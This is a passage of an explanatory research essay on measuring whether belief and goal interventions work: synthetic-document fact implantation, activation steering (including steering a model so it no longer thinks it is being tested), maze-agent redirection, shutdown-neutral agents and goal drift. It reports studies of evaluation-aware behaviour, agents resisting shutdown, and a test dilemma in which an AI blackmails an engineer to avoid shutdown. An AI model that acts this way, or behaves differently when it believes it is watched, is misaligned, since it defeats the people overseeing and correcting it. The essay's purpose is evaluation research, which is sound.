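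Prompting and synthetic documents both produced models that used the fact in indirectly related tasks. A model that held the false belief about cakes applied it when writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit mostly failed at this, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the others.

The two more successful methods differed in how well the fact held up when models were challenged. The researchers told models that they had just been trained on something false, asked them to find errors in text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. So the prompting that did best on Cohen and colleagues' ripple tests makes a model's answers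 about the fact's consequences consistent without making its belief in the fact stable.

Documents didn't work as well for claims that contradict basic science. The model taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. AGM can't represent such a half-accepted belief because it requires every revision to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that requirement contestable, since some claims may be so implausible that nothing could make a person believe them.

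Ripple effects depended heavily on the variety of the documents. When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of a single description instead, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. A score on direct questions is therefore weak evidence of whether the model's other answers have changed to fit the new fact.

The evidence from activations is more ambiguous. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. It tended to classify implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. This held for prompting as well as documents, even though models abandoned prompted beliefs when challenged. A stricter classifier, trained partly on other implanted falsehoods, identified most of the implanted facts as false but missed the most plausible ones from the document method. Slocum and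 colleagues caution that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a fact, because the classifier may have picked up quirks of the invented documents.

A model could do very well on tests of generality by mentioning the fact everywhere, so the researchers also asked questions to which the fact was barely relevant. One model, trained on a false story about the drug Relyvrio, brought it up when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. This is a side effect, since believing something doesn't require talking about it all the time. Adding the ordinary web pages reduced the problem, as did starting each invented document with a marker that the model learned to associate with the topic, but neither removed it completely.

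### One model for any fact

Training on synthetic documents requires a new run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, that believes whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and trained the model on these documents, with each document's fact in the tag before it. Then they filled the tag with facts the model had never seen.

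Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The original model's rate is low partly because the measure excludes responses that mention the prompt. In a related test, the original model went along with the fact in 30% of its responses, but did so without naming the source in only 8%.

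The trained model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact when answering questions about causes and making rough numerical estimates. It did less well when a user twice told it that reliable sources contradicted the fact. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag raised the belief rate, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may only have taught the model not to reveal its source.

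One of their examples shows how easily a test can accidentally assume an answer to a question that the inserted fact leaves open. The fact in the tag was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A test question then asked for the highest national capital in North America, and the expected answer is presumably New York. But the Himalayas are in Asia, so a model that fully accepted the fact could reasonably decide that New York is no longer in North America and answer Mexico City. Whether New York is still in North America depends on which beliefs are more entrenched, which the fact in the tag doesn't determine.

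Sutradhar and Roger also found a side effect that questions about neighbouring facts would not reveal. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an invented mineral called orrenite. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while the model trained on many facts kept most of it. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed for any of the models.

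### Steering toward true answers

Activation steering usually targets a tendency that affects many claims, such as truthfulness, rather than a single fact. Kenneth Li and colleagues popularised this approach in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They shifted the activations of selected attention heads in directions associated with true statements, and tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions.

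A model could avoid every misconception by replying "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. A model that is truthful 90% of the time and informative 60% of the time scores 54%, and one that never gives an informative answer scores 0. On Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, the method raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

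The baseline is a set of correct reference answers, which suits the target because a false answer from the unsteered model isn't worth preserving. Li and colleagues also checked for side effects by measuring how much steering changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text. But the score doesn't measure whether the model's other answers are consistent with the fact it states. A steered model might say correctly that swallowed watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body, then advise a parent to take a child who swallowed some to hospital.

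Steering may have lost its advantage over prompting. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that a group at Google DeepMind found that optimised steering vectors no longer beat prompting on TruthfulQA with Gemini 1.5.

The same post describes an experiment that shows how steering can appear to change a belief when it hasn't. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B what Albert Einstein is best known as, and wrote the start of its reply, which claimed he was a musician. Without steering, the model typically continued with "Just kidding!" and then called him a physicist. Steering removed phrases like "Just kidding!" from all its replies, but the model never went on to describe Einstein as a musician and instead switched to the truth without warning. Someone counting only retractions would have wrongly concluded that the model now accepted the false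 claim.

### Steering the belief that it is being tested

Models can often detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues tried to remove a model's belief that it was being tested. They first trained the model to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code during tests but not in deployment, and to treat a particular cue as a sure sign of a test. Then they steered it with a vector made from the model as it was before this training. The steered model wrote code as if it were deployed, even with the cue in its prompt.

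The baseline was unusually good because the researchers had built the difference into the model and knew how it should behave in deployment. They also measured a consequence of the belief instead of asking the model whether it thought it was in a test. But they chose a harmless consequence that is easy to count. If a model comes to believe it is deployed, it should also expect its emails to reach real people and its deleted files to stay deleted. Its knowledge of Python should stay the same, and the new belief doesn't determine who the user is.

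In real tests of misbehaviour, nobody knows in advance what the deployed model would do. Sutradhar and Roger used their tag to tell models facts about the models' situation in scenarios where an AI agent might act against its company. The tag did not clearly work better than putting the same text in the system prompt or editing the scenario, partly because small models often already acted as if they believed what they were told. They measured only behaviour in these scenarios and do not claim that the models believed the facts.

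If steering makes a model misbehave more often, the vector may have removed its suspicion that it is being tested, but it may also have changed its aims. One could look in the same conversation for other signs that the model believes the situation is real, such as warning the user before doing something irreversible. Asking it whether its emails will reach anyone would be simpler, but the question might make it suspect a test.

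## A goal as target: redirecting an agent in a maze

When a steered model behaves differently, it can be hard to tell whether the steering changed its beliefs or its goal. Goals are easier to study in mazes, because we can watch where an agent goes and calculate the best route to any square. Here, an agent's goal is the outcome its actions tend to bring about.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, steered a neural network that takes a picture of a maze as input and outputs a direction to move. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it on 100,000 computer-generated mazes. In each maze, the network started at the bottom left and was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. Going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner were therefore nearly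 the same behavior during training.

Once the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a square they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close, and straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, though only steps would matter to a good route-finder. So even the unsteered agent, the baseline here, doesn't have one fixed goal.

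### Weakening the pull of the cheese

The first intervention used a "cheese vector", the network's activations for a maze with cheese minus its activations for the same maze without it. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. A second vector was made by opening up a square further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

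Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. The intervention may therefore have changed what the agent detects in the maze without changing its goal. This distinction makes no difference in these mazes, because the cheese has no other use. It would matter if the new goal were to avoid the cheese, since an agent that can't detect the cheese may walk into it.

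### Sending the agent somewhere else

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each laid out like a coarse map of the maze. Eleven of them have high values where the cheese is. In one of these eleven, Mini and colleagues set the value at a different spot to +5.5, changing only one of the layer's 32,768 values. The agent often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese.

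To measure how well this worked, they took the shortest route to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gives to its steps. For a route of $t$ steps,

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the correct step $a_i$ from square $s_i$. On mazes of 13 × 13 squares, with the cheese removed, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

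$P$ is the geometric mean of the step probabilities along a route, so it can be much higher than the agent's success rate. Suppose a route has 20 steps, and the agent takes 19 of them with certainty but the remaining one, at a junction, with probability 0.01. It follows the whole route about once in a hundred attempts, yet $P$ is $0.01^{1/20} \approx 0.79$. An average of 0.695 could therefore include many squares that the agent almost never reaches directly.

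Redirection mostly failed for squares far from the path between the start and the top-right corner. With edits to seven of the channels, $P$ fell from about 0.9 on that path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it. $P$ also fell in larger mazes. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. The method may also depend on the agent having only one kind of target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?* extends the work to an agent with several kinds, and finds that the agent selects among them mainly by suppressing or releasing regions of the map.

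### What should stay the same

If the goal moves to another square, the route should change, and so should every instrumental step, meaning a step that matters only because it helps to reach the goal. If a locked door blocks the way to the new goal, the agent has to fetch a key that it used to walk past. These changes are ripple effects, like the change of country when the Eiffel Tower is relocated. But the agent should still be able to find a path and know where the walls are.

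Mini and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about the walls from an experiment in which they replaced the values in the eleven channels with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place and only the rest of the maze differed. These channels therefore seem to hold little of the information about walls that the agent needs, so editing them shouldn't do much damage to that information.

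One could test this directly in a small maze. The agent starts at S, its old goal is O, its new goal is N, and # marks a wall.

```
.  .  .  .  O
.  #  #  #  #
.  #  .  .  .
.  #  .  #  .
S  .  .  #  N
```

The old route goes up the left side and along the top, which takes 8 steps. The shortest route to N also takes 8 steps: two right, two up, two right and two down. The table compares four things a steered agent might do. Overlap is the number of squares the agent's route shares with the old route, divided by the number of squares on at least one of the two routes. Efficiency is the length of the shortest route to N divided by the number of steps the agent takes, or 0 if it never reaches N.

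| What the agent does | Overlap with the old route | Efficiency in reaching N |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the old route to O | 9/9 = 1.00 | 0 |
| Climbs to the top-left corner, turns back, then goes to N | 5/17 = 0.29 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| Goes two squares right, then pushes against the wall next to N | 1/11 = 0.09 | 0 |
| Takes the shortest route to N | 1/17 = 0.06 | 8/8 = 1.00 |

Ranking routes by their overlap with the old route puts the only flawless one last. Rewarding difference from the old route wouldn't help much, because the agent stuck at the wall would score almost as well as the one that reaches the target.

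Efficiency ranks the routes correctly, but the two routes that score 0 fail for different reasons. The agent that went to O can still find its way, but steering failed to change its goal. The agent at the wall did head for N, but it seems to have lost track of a wall. Scoring each route against the old goal as well separates the two cases, because the first agent gets 1.00 and the second gets 0 again. We should also compare the agent's efficiency before and after steering. If it used to average 0.8 on routes of similar difficulty, an average of 0.8 toward the new goal means that steering didn't harm its navigation.

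### Why the old score has to fall

Outside mazes, researchers often measure an agent's competence by its score at the old goal, which is bound to fall if the goal really changes. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents to win points in text adventure games, then steered them away from harmful choices without retraining them. Classifiers estimate which of the available actions involve, for example, killing, and the agent chooses according to a mixture:

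$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{points}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

The agent's choices depend only on points when $\alpha$ is 0 and only on the classifiers when $\alpha$ is 1. With $\alpha$ at 1, the average score dropped from 29.7 points to 11.9, about what an agent gets by choosing at random.

The steered agents weren't choosing at random, though. On a scale where a random agent scores 100 for killing, the original agents scored 162 and the steered ones 50. An "oracle" agent, which avoids violations by looking up the correct labels, scored 30 for killing and earned only 13.1 points. On the new goal, the steered agents got about 70% of the way from random play to the oracle. They also kept their underlying skill at winning points. The method doesn't change the trained network, so setting $\alpha$ back to 0 restores the old behaviour.

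Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) built this idea into their measure of competence in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained agents to be indifferent to when shutdown happens, so that the agents wouldn't resist it, while still doing as well as possible in the time they have. In one example, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or a coin worth 4 if it first presses a button that delays the shutdown. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 4, while an ideal agent presses it half the time and always takes the best coin within reach, for an average of 3.

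By the old standard, the ideal agent has lost a quarter of its performance. Cullen and colleagues instead divide what it collects by the most it could have collected in the time it chose:

$$\text{usefulness} = \sum_{l} P(l)\,\frac{E(C \mid l)}{\max E(C \mid l)}$$

where $l$ is the length of the run and $C$ the value of the coins. For the ideal agent this is $0.5 \times 4/4 + 0.5 \times 2/2 = 1$. They measure the new preference separately, with a score for neutrality that is highest when the agent chooses each length equally often.

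In mazes that weren't in the training data, agents trained with two standard methods scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. Their usefulness scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of agents trained only to collect coins, possibly because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training mazes.

A language model that the researchers fine-tuned scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. But its task was to pick one of five written options, and the prompt told it which coin it could reach with and without the button. The perfect usefulness score means that it still chose the better coin, which is much easier than finding a way through a maze. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for four language models in a situation unlike their training, where they could pay to influence when shutdown occurs. They did so 5 to 20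 percentage points less often than models with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Steps left over from the old goal

Language-model agents can adopt a new goal without undoing what they did for the old one. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio, with instructions to minimise emissions at first and then switch to maximising profit. In one version, GPT-4o-mini managed the portfolio until ten steps after the switch, and a newer model then took over for another ten steps.

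Most of the newer models identified the right goal. They put each new budget into profitable companies but didn't sell the environmental stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently matched its whole portfolio to the right goal within its ten steps. Menon and colleagues count keeping the environmental stocks as a failure because the instructions explicitly required the agents to use their entire budget.

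Their score looks at everything that the agent currently holds:

$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{current goal}} - B_{\text{other goal}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

Suppose an agent has $800 in environmental stocks and invests a new $200 in profitable ones. Its drift is $0.5 - 0.5 \times (200-800)/1000 = 0.8$, on a scale where 1 means it serves the wrong goal entirely. Someone who asked the agent to state its goal, or checked only its latest purchase, would not notice the drift.

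In another test, the researchers replaced the system prompt halfway through, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but the version that reasons before acting switched to the new goal. As with the agent that went to O, competently pursuing the old goal is a failure of efficacy but doesn't indicate lost ability.

An agent can also take useless steps when nobody has changed its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way through mazes written out as text. When a locked door blocked the path, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. A tester who saw the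 same detours after steering might blame the steering, unless they had also watched the unsteered model.

### Checking what the agent knows about the walls

An agent that takes a bad route may have lost its ability to plan, or it may be planning well with a wrong map. Arghal and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by training a small network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The probe was right for roughly 70% of squares. It usually placed the goal close to its true position but was less reliable about walls.

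On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches will be luck, because in an open grid two of the four directions are often equally good. Still, the result suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from a faulty map.

One could run such a probe before and after steering to check whether the agent still has its information about the walls. Both readings would have to come from the same point in the model's reasoning, because even without steering, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% while the model reasoned about its next move.

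Redirecting this model was also harder than redirecting the agent in the cheese maze. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a maze where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Its moves changed only when they replaced the activations at every layer at once.

### A change that doesn't leave the test

Training can also change an agent's behaviour on a test but little else, and so miss most of what the new goal requires. Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent can serve its own goal by doing something harmful. In one, the agent is about to be shut down and could blackmail the engineer responsible. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faces a very similar dilemma and behaves well. The rate of misbehaviour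 across three tests fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the replies in the transcripts also gave ethical reasons, and to about 1% with more such replies.

However, training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

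This training could have scored very well for specificity because it left most behaviour outside the tested dilemmas unchanged. But the target was an agent that behaves well in general, so behaviour should have changed in far more situations than the tests covered.

Training did better with a different dataset, made up of conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice. With 3 million tokens, it reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies did, and the resulting model also did best in the audit. Success on the tests is better evidence of a general change here, because the training looked so unlike them.

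### Knowing what the new goal requires

All of this assumes that the tester knows the new goal, and one could object that the tester can never determine it from behaviour. Suppose we steer an agent in the small maze and it walks to N. Its goal might be the object at N, the bottom-right corner, or whichever square is the longest walk from O. In this maze, all three require the same eight steps. In a maze where they require different steps, a tester who assumes the wrong goal will record a required change as damage.

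The same difficulty applies to training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them identically on examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values, so the examples alone did not determine what the models learned.

The best reply is to test the agent in mazes where the candidate goals would lead it to different places. If we move the object to the middle of the maze and the agent still goes to the corner, the object wasn't its goal. Moving the cheese showed in this way that the agent was drawn to the corner. One maze isn't enough, because the cheese agent's choice varied with distance, and an agent can also miss its goal through lack of skill. The tests should therefore include various distances and some easy mazes.

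Even many tests may not narrow the candidate goals down to one. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent pursues it optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the tester can design those environments. Arghal and colleagues, who cite this result, think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

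But a tester doesn't need to identify the goal uniquely to judge a route. If every remaining candidate goal requires the agent to go left at a junction, going left is a required change. If some require left and others right, the tester should leave that junction out of the score, just as a fair test of the tower in Rome leaves out the number of visitors.
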